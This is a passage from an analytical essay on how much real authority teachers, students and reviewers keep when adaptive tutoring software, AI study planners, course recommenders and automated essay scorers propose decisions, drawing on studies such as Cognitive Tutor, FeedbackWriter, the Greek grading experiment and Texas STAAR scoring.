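An override rate combines overrides that reflect different disagreements. A teacher who moves one struggling student is rejecting the software's decision about that student, while a teacher who takes everyone out of a section may disagree only with the curriculum, not with the software's estimates.

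Teachers rarely reassigned students to an earlier unit. In the first year, 52 per cent of reassignments moved the student to the next unit and only 2 per cent to an earlier one. In the second year the figures were 24 and 8 per cent, and many more students moved to units further away. Going back was the obvious remedy if the software had credited a student with a skill she didn't have. Either the software seldom made this mistake or teachers seldom noticed it, and the logs don't show which.

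Only teachers could reassign a student, but the school they worked in made a large difference to whether they did. Israni and colleagues estimated that, in the second year, differences between schools accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in reassignment, between states for 21 per cent, between units for 14 per cent, between classrooms for 6 per cent and between individual students for 1 per cent. They conclude that state or school policies largely determined what teachers did. I would put it less strongly, because teachers in one school also have the same exam timetable and similar students, and 18 schools are few for such estimates. In Kentucky, half of the second year's variation lay between classrooms. Still, if teachers had mostly been responding to individual students, the student share should have been well above 1 per cent.

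The timing also suggests outside pressure. Teachers made 91 reassignments in the first half of the first year and 991 in the second half, as state exams approached, though they may also have needed a few months to learn the tool. In the second year, Michigan's teachers instead made 245 of their 275 reassignments before January.

Schools had a much more powerful way to change the sequence, which was to customise the curriculum. In the second year, some schools in Texas, Michigan and Kentucky asked for versions that left out or reordered units, usually to match state standards or test dates. Texas switched to them almost entirely. The reassignment figures don't capture these changes. A student who mastered every section in her school's chosen order counts in the table as having followed the software, although the school had decided much of what she studied by changing the policy rather than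 overriding individual actions. Even so, algebra sections in the customised versions ended in reassignment about twice as often as those in the standard one (3 per cent against 1.4), so changing the sequence didn't eliminate overrides.

### Did reassigned students learn less?

Students whom a teacher had reassigned at least once scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on the final algebra test than classmates with similar earlier scores and backgrounds. This gap is almost three-quarters as large as the benefit of the whole course in its second year. If the reassignments had caused it, it would be a strong argument against letting teachers override the tutor.

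Reassigning students may not have lowered their scores. RAND randomly chose which schools used the course, but not which students were reassigned. Teachers often moved students who had fallen behind, and those students would probably have scored lower anyway. Adjusting for an earlier test helps only partly, because 15 per cent of students had no score on it and a test taken before the course can't show who got stuck during it.

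Israni and colleagues calculated how much a hidden factor could change their estimate. If something unmeasured predicted both reassignment and final scores as well as the earlier test did, the plausible range for the effect of overriding would run from −0.29, which is serious damage, to −0.01, which is practically none. A weaker hidden factor would leave a range of −0.22 to −0.08. They think hidden factors probably don't explain the whole gap, which seems fair, but its size is too uncertain to be much use to a teacher deciding whether to move a student.

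The estimate also compares students only with their own classmates. It is therefore of little use for judging moves of an entire class, which leave no unmoved classmates to compare. When the comparison was not limited to classmates, students with more reassignments tended to gain *more* over the year. The estimated effect also varied widely between classrooms and was positive in some.

The course worked in the second year, when teachers and schools departed from its sequence more, but this isn't good evidence for overrides either. The students were different, teachers had a year's experience, and the typical student spent 24 hours on the software instead of 33. Finding out whether overrides help would require an experiment that varies who may change the sequence, and later experiments on learner and teacher choice come closer to that.

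### Three hundred million lessons

Adaptive products have since spread to millions of pupils, but more data doesn't necessarily make the overrides visible. *How Students Use Digital Learning Materials* (Auletto, 2024) analysed more than 300 million lessons that 4.3 million American primary pupils completed in i-Ready during the 2021–22 school year. i-Ready tests each pupil and uses the result to build a personal path of online mathematics and reading lessons. Its vendor, Curriculum Associates, is a partner in the research centre that published the analysis.

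The typical pupil completed 66 lessons, and pupils did 83 per cent of all lessons during school hours. But the figures don't separate lessons that the software chose from lessons that a teacher assigned, so they don't show how often teachers overrode the software. Auletto suggests that future research examine how schools direct pupils to use such platforms. The much smaller Cognitive Tutor study is more informative here because its logs recorded why each section ended.

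Two of the i-Ready figures bear on who decides. One concerns pupils who fail a lesson, whom the software prompts to try again. Pupils passed 88 per cent of lesson topics at the first attempt, failed and tried again in about 12 per cent, and failed and stopped in fewer than 1 per cent. So pupils who failed mostly did as the software prompted, whether because they agreed, because a teacher was watching or because they saw no other way forward. They never passed a third of the topics they tried again, or about four topics in every hundred. It would be useful to know whether the pupil, the teacher, the software or the end of the school year put a stop to those attempts.

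The other figure is total time. Curriculum Associates recommends 30 to 45 minutes a week in each subject. 78 per cent of pupils used i-Ready for both mathematics and reading, which for them comes to at least 36 hours over a 36-week school year. The typical pupil spent 22 hours. Somebody was evidently departing from this recommendation on a large scale, by deciding how long the software ran rather than what it taught.

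Curriculum Associates states in *Setting the Record Straight on i-Ready* that the product does not dictate instruction and that "teachers remain fully in control". This may well be accurate as a description of formal authority over a whole school day, since most teaching happens away from the software. But it doesn't show how often teachers change the next lesson on a pupil's path. To show that, the company would have to publish how many lessons teachers added, removed or reordered, and how many they left unchanged.

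### Plans that students can edit

Software can also recommend material and leave the student free to decline it. *Adaptive Learning Mechanisms for Learning Management Systems* (2025), a review of research on adaptive course software, distinguishes designs that recommend content from designs that select it, which forces the change on the student. Among designs tied to a specific learning management system (the software that hosts a course's materials), 54 per cent recommended content and 68 per cent selected it, with some doing both. Among designs that work independently of any such system, 28 per cent recommended content and 72 per cent selected it. These figures show how many designs let students decline content, not how often students do so.

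Study planners for independent learners go further and let the student edit the whole sequence. In *PlanGlow*, Chun, Chen and colleagues (2025) built one using OpenAI's GPT-4o. A student enters a subject, a goal, her current level and her available time. The system returns a plan by week and day, with a reason for each topic and a video to watch. She can change her entries to get a new plan, ask for changes in a chat window, or swap a video for one of up to ten alternatives.

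Before building it, the researchers surveyed 28 people, ten of whom had used AI to make study plans. All ten said the plans needed correcting at least occasionally, and seven said frequently or always. These answers suggest that people like them would use editing tools heavily.

In a test of PlanGlow, 24 students at Texas A&M University each made plans with it and two other systems in a single session of up to an hour and a half. They were quite willing to overrule PlanGlow's choice of videos, selecting 3.5 alternatives on average, but seldom used the tools for changing the plan's goals, level or schedule. Only two students used the in-line editor, making two changes each, and students used the chat 0.63 times on average.

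Chun and colleagues suggest that students had little need to modify a plan they used only once. That is probably a large part of the explanation, since nobody had to follow the plan and students usually find out that a session is too long only when they do it. The way the system presents the choices may matter too. Students can swap a video with one click on a visible list, but to change the plan they have to work out what is wrong with it and wait for a new one, and three participants complained that the system was slow.

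The students' ratings fit this reading. Students found PlanGlow more efficient at producing the plan they wanted than either GPT-4o in a plain interface or Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, but they didn't feel significantly more able to revise the plan. Both ratings counted towards the study's measure of "controllability", but only the second is about changing what the system decided.

PlanGlow limited students' choices to YouTube videos, both in its plans and in all ten alternatives. One participant was glad to add a favourite YouTuber, but a student who learns best from a textbook could reject every suggestion without being offered a textbook. The researchers acknowledge this limit and plan to add other materials.

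*LearnMate* (2025) describes a planner that also starts from the student's stated preferences, such as two hours every evening with a break every 40 minutes. Its successor, *LearnMate²*, can adjust a plan that no longer fits. In the version tested by Wang, Lee and Mutlu (2026), a student takes a quiz after studying and can then press a button to request an adjusted plan. The system might give a difficult topic more time or change the order, and the student accepts, modifies or rejects the changes. The student can therefore initiate changes as well as veto them.

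Sixteen adults used both LearnMate² and Khan Academy with Google's Gemini as an assistant, in one session of about 90 minutes. They scored higher with LearnMate² on both history quizzes (13.4 against 10.9 out of 15, and 7.9 against 5.9 out of 10). The scores are not evidence about the right to reject a change, because participants took the quizzes before they revised their plans. Wang and colleagues don't report how many changes participants accepted, modified or rejected.

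In interviews, five of the 16 said they preferred sharing the planning to having the system do all of it. One of them liked to treat the system's plan as a rough outline and fine-tune it, but also said they found it easier to let the system adjust things when feeling lazy.

### Changes that need the learner's approval

With an editable plan, the student has to notice that something is wrong. *Agentic University* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proposes changes itself but needs the learner's approval to make them. Several AI agents, with roles such as planning, mentoring and assessment, build a course of study around the learner's goal. When she struggles, three separately prompted language models judge how well she understands the topic, applies it to new tasks and works without help. If their judgements differ too much, they review one another's reasoning. The system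 then averages their estimates, giving more weight to the models that report more confidence.

If the resulting gap is small, the path does not change. If the gap is large enough, the system drafts an extra activity. For a gap in understanding, this is a lesson before the difficult topic. For a gap in application or independence, it is practice after the topic. The system adds the activity to the path only once the learner confirms it.

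This is the approval rule from the earlier comparison, except that the learner approves the change instead of the teacher. If she does nothing, she continues without the extra help. That protects her time, but if she is missing a prerequisite, ignoring the message could set her back more than an unnecessary lesson would. She can also veto only the changes the system proposes, so she isn't asked about a gap that falls just short of the cut-off.

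The researchers tested the system on 32 people aged 18 to 30. Sixteen used Agentic University and 16 used GenMentor, another system built from AI agents, over about 54 hours, including the tests. Scores on a 50-point test rose by 12.2 points with Agentic University and 5.6 with GenMentor. The Agentic University group started about three points lower, so it had somewhat more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

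Fan, Zhou and colleagues note that GenMentor also prompts learners for approval before it changes a path, so the right to approve changes can't explain the difference. The systems differed in many other ways. Agentic University had videos, written projects and a simulated workplace task, while GenMentor had texts and quizzes. Learners rated their agency and engagement at 77 out of 100 with Agentic University and 63 with GenMentor, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

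The systems differed in who initiated revisions. Agentic University proposed them, whereas GenMentor's learners had to press a "Replan" button. Thirteen of 16 Agentic University learners reported a revision, compared with seven of 16 GenMentor learners. With groups this small, the gap could be due to chance, and one system's paths may have needed more revision than the other's. But we would expect such a gap if people get fewer changes when they have to ask for them than when they only have to agree to them.

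The study doesn't report how many proposals learners refused. The thirteen learners who reported a revision might each have approved the only proposal they received, or each refused four and approved the fifth. Those would be very different findings about effective authority. Fan, Zhou and colleagues leave to future work what happens when a learner rejects a change or challenges a diagnosis, and whether her input has a lasting effect on what the agents do next. I think they should have studied this first, because the system's central promise is that the learner keeps control over the path.

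In this test, the researchers also set the same goal for all 32 learners, becoming a product manager for AI video generation, so that they could compare test scores. In ordinary use the learner states her own goal, and the system works out the stages from career paths and job descriptions. Her influence then depends heavily on how the software interprets a sentence or two about what she wants.

### From a stated goal to a list of courses

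The same translation happens in course recommenders, which suggest courses for the coming term, and in degree planners, which lay out several years. Borchers and colleagues note that the assumptions about agency built into tools matter more as the tools begin to influence longer-term decisions such as course selection. A poor course choice can delay a student by a term or a year.

Suppose a second-year biology student tells a course recommender that she wants to work in public health. The software must first turn that goal into something it can compare with a course catalogue, such as a list of skills found in job advertisements or the courses taken by earlier students who went into public health. Each method leaves out different things. The second, for example, can't recommend a course that started last year, because nobody who took it has graduated yet.

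The software then applies the rules. Of 400 courses, say, she lacks the prerequisites for 250, another 60 clash with her timetable, and 30 more don't count towards her degree. The software ranks the remaining 60 and shows her the top eight. She can refuse all eight, so she has complete formal authority over the list. But she never sees the other 52 courses open to her unless she searches for them. She also doesn't see the 30 that wouldn't count towards her degree, though she might have wanted one anyway. An adviser who can waive a prerequisite could open up some of the 250, but only if the adviser or the student thinks of a course that isn't on the screen.

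A degree planner can remove options years in advance. If epidemiology requires biostatistics, biostatistics requires calculus, and the university teaches each course once a year, a student must start calculus by her second year to take epidemiology in her fourth. The planner may leave calculus out if her goal in the second year is laboratory work. If she turns to public health a year later, epidemiology will no longer fit into a four-year degree, and the planner will correctly leave it off her list of options. The list would not show that an earlier plan had ruled it out. The planner could warn her in the second year which later courses she would lose by skipping calculus, which would give her more authority than a longer list of courses would.

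Compulsory courses can make students seem to follow lists of recommended courses more closely than they do. If a student takes four courses and three were on the list, the match is 75 per cent. But if two of those three were compulsory, she followed the list in only one of her two free choices.

A university could measure how much the list changes those free choices by showing it to a random half of its students or advisers, as in the Wisconsin court study. The comparison should include courses that the list left out, because people can't visibly reject a course the list never showed them.

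## Who decides the grade when software proposes it?

Students can't ignore a grade the way they can ignore a course recommendation. When software proposes the grade, who decides it depends largely on whether anyone examines the proposal before it counts, and on what happens if nobody does. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a tool whose designers had considered both questions. The trial ran in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan in early 2025, with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants.

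The tool, FeedbackWriter, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each essay against about 35 marking criteria. For each criterion, it highlights the sentences that seem relevant, assesses whether the student has met it, and drafts a comment. Next to the draft, the assistant sees a stock comment from earlier semesters. The final comment box and the score start empty. The assistant can insert either suggestion with a click, edit it, or write something else. Students receive only comments that an assistant has put in the box.

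The assistants wrote 6,121 comments on 703 essays this way, taking 51.3 per cent of them from the AI's drafts and about 22 per cent from the stock comments. The software drafts a comment for every criterion, and the assistants used only about one draft in eight, so the choice of which points a student would hear about was mostly theirs. But they changed only 806 (18 per cent) of the roughly 4,500 suggestions they inserted. Some edits added a hint or quoted the sentence that needed work. Others replaced several small comments with one, because the student had missed a whole concept.

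### Judgements that stood by default

FeedbackWriter's comments needed approval, but its judgements on the criteria did not. It filled in a checkbox for each criterion, and that judgement stood unless the assistant clicked to reverse it.

Assistants kept 88.7 per cent of these judgements and corrected 11.3 per cent, although the paper's average of 2.83 corrections per essay implies a lower correction rate of about 8 per cent. Lu and colleagues describe the kept judgements as approved, but these include any that an assistant left unchanged without checking.

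A separate check gives some idea of how many errors the assistants missed. An expert spent more than 13 hours judging 60 of the essays against the same criteria, and GPT-4o's judgements matched the expert's 84.6 per cent of the time. If about 15.4 per cent of the AI's judgements were also wrong in the essays the assistants handled, an override rate of 11.3 per cent means that they caught at most 73 per cent of the errors. An override rate of 8 per cent means that they caught at most about half. These figures are rough because they assume that one expert was always right and that the 60 essays were typical.

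Assistants also reversed far more of the AI's judgements on the first assignment (between four and five per essay) than on the second (fewer than one). Lu and colleagues think this is because the second assignment had clearer criteria, which the instructors had broken down into specific points. Growing complacency can't explain the drop, because the assistants who used the AI for the second assignment had marked the first without it. But they may have been less careful than those who used it for the first, and planted errors would have shown whether they were.

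In interviews, all the assistants said they made their own judgement before looking at the AI's. The interface didn't require this, since it showed the AI's judgement from the start. But it gave the assistants a reason to correct the AI's mistakes, because they used the judgements to work out the score. They adjusted the highlighting only 11 times in the study, since it affected neither the score nor the comments.

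Students who received the AI-assisted feedback wrote better revisions, scoring half a standard deviation higher (*d* = 0.50), or about 5 percentage points. They did no better on a test of the same economics after handing in the revision. The assistants spent as long on each essay as they did without AI. The essay scores need caution because GPT-4o produced them using the same procedure that had generated the feedback. Students who had just read GPT-4o's feedback on what was missing may have become better at meeting its scoring criteria. The expert's check shows that the scores were fairly accurate overall, but not that they were equally accurate for both groups.

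The trial compared AI suggestions with no AI suggestions, so it can't show whether the empty boxes made the assistants more careful than boxes filled with AI text would have. The assistants' scores agreed more closely when they used the AI. That could be because they applied the criteria more faithfully, or because they all started from the same proposal.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or a machine

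Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers can test for it in grading by planting wrong marks that some teachers believe came from a machine and others believe came from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list of which of its five answers were right. Every exercise came with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system. Some teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. The others saw one with only one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposal was too lenient. The teachers then gave the mark they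 thought the work deserved.

Every proposed grade was three marks away from the fair mark, so dividing the average distance between the teachers' marks and the fair mark by three gives roughly the share of the error that the teachers did not correct.

| Fair mark | Who supposedly proposed 5/10 | Average distance from the fair mark | Rough share of the error left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.38 | 46% |
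| 8 | AI | 1.58 | 53% |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.93 | 64% |
| 2 | AI | 1.81 | 60% |

In the headline result, a harsh mark survived more often when it carried an AI label, with a gap 22 per cent larger than under a human label. The averages in the table differ by only 0.20 marks (14 per cent), and the larger figure comes from a regression. Comparing teachers of the same subject in the same county raises the difference to 0.264 marks (19 per cent), and also adjusting for characteristics such as age, education and how generously a teacher marked an earlier exercise raises it to 0.300 (22 per cent). Random assignment makes the comparison fair with or without adjustment, though adjustment can make an estimate more precise. The plausible range for the adjusted figure runs from 0.10 to 0.50 marks, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the label mattered than of how much it mattered.

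For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference. This part of the experiment was much less precise, with a plausible range from −0.63 to 0.41 marks, so the effect could still be as big as the one for harsh marks. But in an analysis combining both cases, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

The AI label explains only a small part of the errors that remained. When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague left almost half of the error uncorrected, and the AI label added between 7 and 10 percentage points to that share. A school that worries only about teachers trusting AI too much would miss that any mark already on the page may influence the next person to read the work.

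How much the software's proposal influences teachers' marks is unclear, because no group marked the exercises without seeing one. A teacher who gives a weak pupil 3 instead of 2 for trying has marked too high without deferring to the software. Such generosity moves marks towards the proposed 5 when the fair mark is 2 and away from it when the fair mark is 8, so it could explain why teachers left more of the error uncorrected when the proposal was too lenient. An average of 46 per cent could also mean that nearly half of the teachers kept the 5 and the rest gave 8.

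### Why teachers deferred, and which ones

After marking, the teachers rated the proposer's ability, intent, fairness and responsibility, and how well they themselves understood the reasoning behind the proposed mark. In the harsh case, Goulas and colleagues attribute about 73 per cent of the label's effect to perceived ability and 47 per cent to perceived responsibility. These shares add up to more than 100 per cent because the researchers tested each perception separately and the ratings overlap.

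The researchers explain this by saying that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence and saw the AI as more able than the colleague. But elsewhere the paper reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one. These two accounts seem to conflict. The teachers also gave the ratings after choosing a mark, so some who had kept the 5 may have rated its source more highly to justify their choice. The researchers call this part of the evidence suggestive.

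When the AI graded leniently, teachers rated it lower on all five points, and lower ratings were associated with firmer corrections. This fits the simpler idea that people are more sceptical of generous grades from a machine than of strict ones.

The label affected harsh marks most among humanities teachers (0.53 marks), teachers confident with technology (0.49), teachers under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). The effect was small and not significant among science and mathematics teachers, teachers less confident with technology, older teachers and those with only a first degree. Some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, a school might well choose younger, technically confident staff to supervise an AI grader, and these results give no reason to think they would be better at it.

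The teachers' general distrust of AI grading didn't protect them either. On a scale from −5 to 5, they rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.0 on average and its ethical acceptability at −1.3.

Teachers might defer to the software more or less in real marking than they did in this experiment. The list of right and wrong answers made the error unusually easy to see, and a teacher with forty essays and no such list might miss more. On the other hand, the pupil was imaginary, nothing depended on the mark, and the typical teacher finished the whole survey in about seven minutes. In a real class, the pupil can complain and the teacher may remember that this pupil normally gets 8. Each teacher also saw only one exercise, so the experiment can't show what happens after a month in which the software has usually been right.

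The Michigan assistants said GPT-4o tended to be too strict and they preferred it that way. If it wrongly marked something as missing, they could find the passage and correct the mistake, but they might never look again at something it had wrongly accepted. Their preference is sensible for comments on a draft, where an unnecessary comment wastes a few minutes of the student's time. It is riskier for final grades if teachers are slower to correct an AI's harsh marks than a colleague's.

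### What reviewers have to catch

The errors a reviewer sees depend on the software. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describes a 2026 study of 761 psychology essays from three British universities. The researchers compared the original marks with those from three AI models available that April. The models put 63 per cent of the Cambridge essays in the same degree class as the examiners did, 53 per cent at Nottingham and 35 per cent at Manchester Metropolitan. They marked strong essays several marks too low and weak ones several marks too high. They also rewarded length, wide vocabulary and complicated sentences.

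The best students are therefore the most likely to be marked too harshly, and the Greek teachers corrected harsh marks less when they came from an AI. The models also agreed with one another much more closely than with the human examiners, so a department that used a second model to check the first would probably get the same mistake twice and take it for confirmation. Later models may be more accurate, but a department would have to test that on its own essays, because the results varied so much between the three universities.

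AlGhamdi found three kinds of recurring error in the AI's grading of the handwritten computer graphics exams described earlier. The AI gave credit for the right keywords without checking whether the student understood them, misread corrections to multiple-choice answers, and looked at the wrong part of some drawings. A reviewer can check a drawing quickly, but an answer full of the right keywords may also fool a person who skims it.

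Software can make better use of a reviewer's time by handing over the items it cannot grade with high confidence. AlGhamdi describes a study by Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica that tested this on a calculus exam at ETH Zürich. When the AI graded everything, its marks accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the human marks. When it graded only the items on which it had high confidence, the figure rose to 95 per cent, but people then had to grade about 70 per cent of the items, so the software was assisting the human markers much more than replacing them.

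### How Texas and Massachusetts divide the scoring

American state tests produce far more writing than a university exam, and people read much less of it. Texas redesigned its STAAR tests to include six to seven times as many written answers. According to San Antonio Report, officials expected human scoring of all of them to cost $15 million to $20 million. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and would need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, when an automated scoring engine took over much of the scoring.

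The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to score at least a quarter of the answers. The reading and writing tests produced 9.69 million answers in spring 2024, according to the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. Depending on the answer, either a person or the scoring engine determined the final score. People did so for 28.2 per cent of the answers, and the engine for the rest.

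| Answer | Who determines the score |
|---|---|
| Essay of fewer than nine words | The engine gives 0, and nobody reads it |
| Random sample of about 10% | A person |
| Unusual wording or an unusual score | An expert scorer |
| Engine's confidence in the lowest tenth | A person |
| Any other answer in English | The engine |
| Any answer on the Spanish-language test | A person |

The people who score these answers don't see the engine's score, and theirs replaces it. This avoids the problem in the Greek experiment, because scorers can't defer to a score they haven't seen. But the engine still plays a large part in determining which answers people read. An answer goes to a person if the engine's score has low confidence. When a wrong score has high confidence and nothing about the answer looks unusual, only the random sample can catch the mistake, so about nine in ten such errors will reach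 the student unless somebody challenges the score.

People can still correct the engine as a whole. During the 2024 tests, the state's contractor retrained it on the random sample that people had scored, then had it rescore every answer. The score a person gave one essay could therefore affect the scores of thousands of others.

In Massachusetts, a computer gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and a person also scores 10 per cent of them, according to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay. People score all the short written answers.

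### A six that became a zero

In July 2025, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some of the scores didn't fit the students' essays. The state had sent schools preliminary results and given them time to report problems. The teacher alerted the principal and the district, whose assistant superintendent rescored three essays. One score was off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and she gave it a 6.

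*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (Boston.com, 2025) reports that the state's contractor then found a technical fault that had affected about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. The contractor rescored them, and the state had resolved the issue by early August.

Fewer than one essay in 500 was wrong, so the system's overall accuracy may have looked normal. If people had scored a random tenth of the affected essays, they would have read about 140 of them. Either nobody followed up the differences between the two scores, or nobody noticed them among the ordinary disagreements between scorers. A second reading meant to check the engine's average accuracy does little for an individual student unless a large gap between the two scores automatically sends the essay to a person for review.

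The Lowell teacher had no power to change a score, but she knew the students, could read their essays, and had someone to tell before the deadline passed. She had the right to question the scores, and doing so led to corrections in 145 school districts. If the state had published only the final scores in the autumn, she might have had the same doubts but been unable to act on them.

The assistant superintendent told Boston.com that scoring 10 per cent by hand may not yet be enough for results that matter this much. More second readings would help, but having a person check every zero given to a full-length essay would probably be cheaper.

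### Appeals that depend on the district

Texas lets parents and districts ask for a person to rescore an answer. Parents must apply through the district's testing staff, and there is a fee unless the score changes. In 2025, Dallas sent 5,420 tests for rescoring, and 35 per cent came back with higher scores, according to *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (The Dallas Morning News, 2025). The year before, about 43 per cent did, according to *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, by the Texas teachers' association ATPE. For third-graders in 2025, the figure was 85 per cent in Dallas and 70 per cent across the state at the time of writing.

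These figures don't mean that the engine gets a third of its scores wrong, because a district that pays for failed appeals has good reason to send in only the answers most likely to go up. Two people can also score the same borderline essay differently. A fair estimate would need a random sample. The state has one, and reports that the engine met all its accuracy criteria there. The state's finding and the Dallas results can both be right, because an engine that is accurate on average can still make many mistakes that a district can find if it looks.

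The Austin Chronicle reports that 38 schools in Arlington received higher ratings in December 2025 after people rescored their students' tests, and that at least one school's rating rose from an F to a D. Districts that have the staff and money to look for doubtful scores therefore have more influence over their results than districts that don't.

The Texas Tribune reports that another round of rescoring in Texas, part of an annual review, improved scores on about 1.7 per cent of more than 1.6 million exams. The reviewers were checking answers that consisted of a number, word or short phrase. The engine had scored none of those answers, so the changes are not evidence about the engine.

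A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature would change who can start an appeal by letting parents whose child has failed have a person rescore machine-scored work free of charge. It would also have schools tell parents when a machine has scored their child's work, which would make the score easier to challenge.

Students can hold the right to have a person regrade their work. In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to grade 88 per cent of 3,080 short answers in four university courses. For each question, the instructor wrote the criteria and graded about ten answers as examples. Students could ask a person to regrade any answer, at the risk of a lower mark. They did so for 1.41 per cent of answers, and slightly more often when a person had graded the answer originally.

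The low rate suggests that serious undermarking was rare, but it doesn't measure overmarking, since nobody complained about marks that were too high. The risk of losing marks may also have put off students with reasonable doubts. The only request that made a real difference concerned a person's error in copying the AI's output into the gradebook.

### England's A-levels in 2020

In all these cases, somebody could ask for a second look at an individual piece of work. In England in 2020 there was no work to review, because the pandemic had led the government to cancel that summer's A-levels, the exams that largely determine university admission. Schools instead submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject.

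Ofqual, the exam regulator, feared that teachers' grades would be too generous and would vary between schools. It used a statistical model to estimate how many students at each school should get each grade, based on the school's recent results and the current students' earlier attainment. It then assigned those grades in the order that teachers had ranked their students. In large classes, a teacher's ranking affected a student's result, but the grade the teacher had proposed did not. In very small classes, where statistics are unreliable, students received the grades their teachers had proposed.

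When the results came out on 13 August, about 39 per cent of grades were lower than the schools had proposed. The national distribution looked much like that of earlier years, as Ofqual had intended. But an outstanding student at a school with few past successes could lose a grade because of earlier students' results. After protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the model on 17 August. Students received their school's grade, or the model's if it was higher.

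The model was far simpler than current AI, and it replaced teachers' grades instead of proposing grades to them. It is still a useful warning about what "teacher input" can mean. Individual appeals would have been a slow way to fix a problem on this scale. Students got their grades back through a political decision to discard the rule.

### Flags for cheating

Software also suggests when a student may have cheated. Online proctoring tools flag students who look away from the screen or have someone else in the room, and AI-text detectors estimate how likely it is that a chatbot wrote an essay. A teacher or misconduct panel normally makes the final decision, but there are few published figures on how many flags anyone examines.

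In 2021 ProctorU, an American proctoring company, announced that it would stop selling a service that relied on software alone. The company said institutions were reviewing only about a tenth of the sessions that the software had flagged.

If nothing happens to the other nine-tenths, honest students are safe and the flags mostly waste money. If an instructor treats a flag as proof, the software has in effect decided the case. When cheating is rare, even a tool with a low error rate can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose 20 of 1,000 students cheat, and the software flags 90 per cent of the cheats and 5 per cent of the honest students. It would flag 18 cheats and 49 honest students, so almost three-quarters of those flagged would be honest.

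Flags from some tools are also harder to review than others. A proctoring flag usually comes with a recording, so a person can watch the flagged moment and see, for example, that the student was looking at a cat. A detector that reports "85 per cent AI" gives the teacher only a number. To check it, she needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts, the document's editing history or a conversation with the student about the argument. Without any of these, her right to dismiss the flag is only formal, because she has no basis for using it.

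### Whether students want a human reader

Students often object to AI grading even when they like AI feedback. In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 19 teachers in Washington state who tried a grading platform. In the typical class, the AI graded 92 per cent of submitted work. One science teacher asked students whether they would mind if the AI graded everything. They all objected, because they wanted their teacher to read their work and see their jokes and emotions, and they feared that the AI would work like a checklist. However, the teacher thought the AI gave better feedback than she or he did, and the students thought it would be great for checking their work before they handed it in.

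This is one teacher's account of one group, but the Cambridge-led study found a similar attitude among university students. Many said they would feel cheated if AI marked their work. Yet when the researchers kept AI comments to the same length as human ones, staff and students struggled to tell them apart. Students apparently want a person to have read their work, since the quality of the comments can't be their only objection.

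Students' views of AI grading also depend on the alternative. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (Orgill, Rice and colleagues, 2026), 155 students on an introductory computing course explained pieces of code and got feedback from an AI grader. They preferred immediate feedback from the AI to delayed feedback from a person. They were also willing to have an AI grade their exams, but were keener to use it for exam preparation. Telling half of the students how accurate the grader had been on earlier answers made them rate its accuracy more highly, but no more willing to have it grade them on a test.

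The code explanations were short, with little room for jokes or emotions, so students may reasonably care less about who reads them. They may feel differently about an essay that took a week to write. Essays are also where AI could help teachers most. In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026) calculates that a teacher who marks 50 essays of 1,500 words and writes 200 words of feedback on each must read and write 85,000 words in total, almost the length of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. He adds that some learning platforms now advertise AI grading as a built-in feature.

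A teacher can read every essay and still leave the software's mark in place each time, so having a human reader does not mean that a human decides the grade. To provide both, the teacher could read each essay and record a mark before seeing the software's, then look again wherever the two are far apart. This would save her little or no time on the marking itself, which was also true of FeedbackWriter.

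## Who decides when a student gets help, and what kind?

Most of the authority over help lies with whoever starts it and whoever picks its form. A student can appeal a grade after she gets it, but help comes while she is working, and nobody can take back a hint once she has read it.

A student can request help, the software can offer it unprompted, or a teacher can send it. Requests leave the decision with the student, but she has to notice that she is stuck and be willing to say so. Software that offers help after several mistakes reaches students who would never ask, but it also interrupts some who were about to work the problem out. A teacher can take account of things the software has no record of, such as a bad morning, but can only help the students she notices.

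Many platforms combine several ways of starting help. On Eedi, a British mathematics platform described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, students can ask to chat with a human tutor, a wrong answer brings up a written hint, and teachers can see which misconceptions their class has. But whoever starts the help does not necessarily direct the work that follows.

### Leading the conversation and directing the work

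A student can ask all the questions in a chat and still do whatever the tutor says. *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (Chu-Carroll and Brown, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of initiative in a conversation about a shared task. A person has the dialogue initiative when they lead the conversation in order to establish a shared belief, for example by pointing out a mistake, and the task initiative when they propose what to do.

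In their example, a student tells an adviser that he wants to take a course on natural language processing to meet a seminar requirement, and asks who teaches it. If the adviser just names the lecturer, the student keeps both the dialogue initiative and the task initiative. If she replies that he can't take the course because he lacks a prerequisite, she takes the dialogue initiative, but he still has to work out what to do instead. If she adds that he should take distributed programming and sit in on the language processing course, she takes the task initiative as well.

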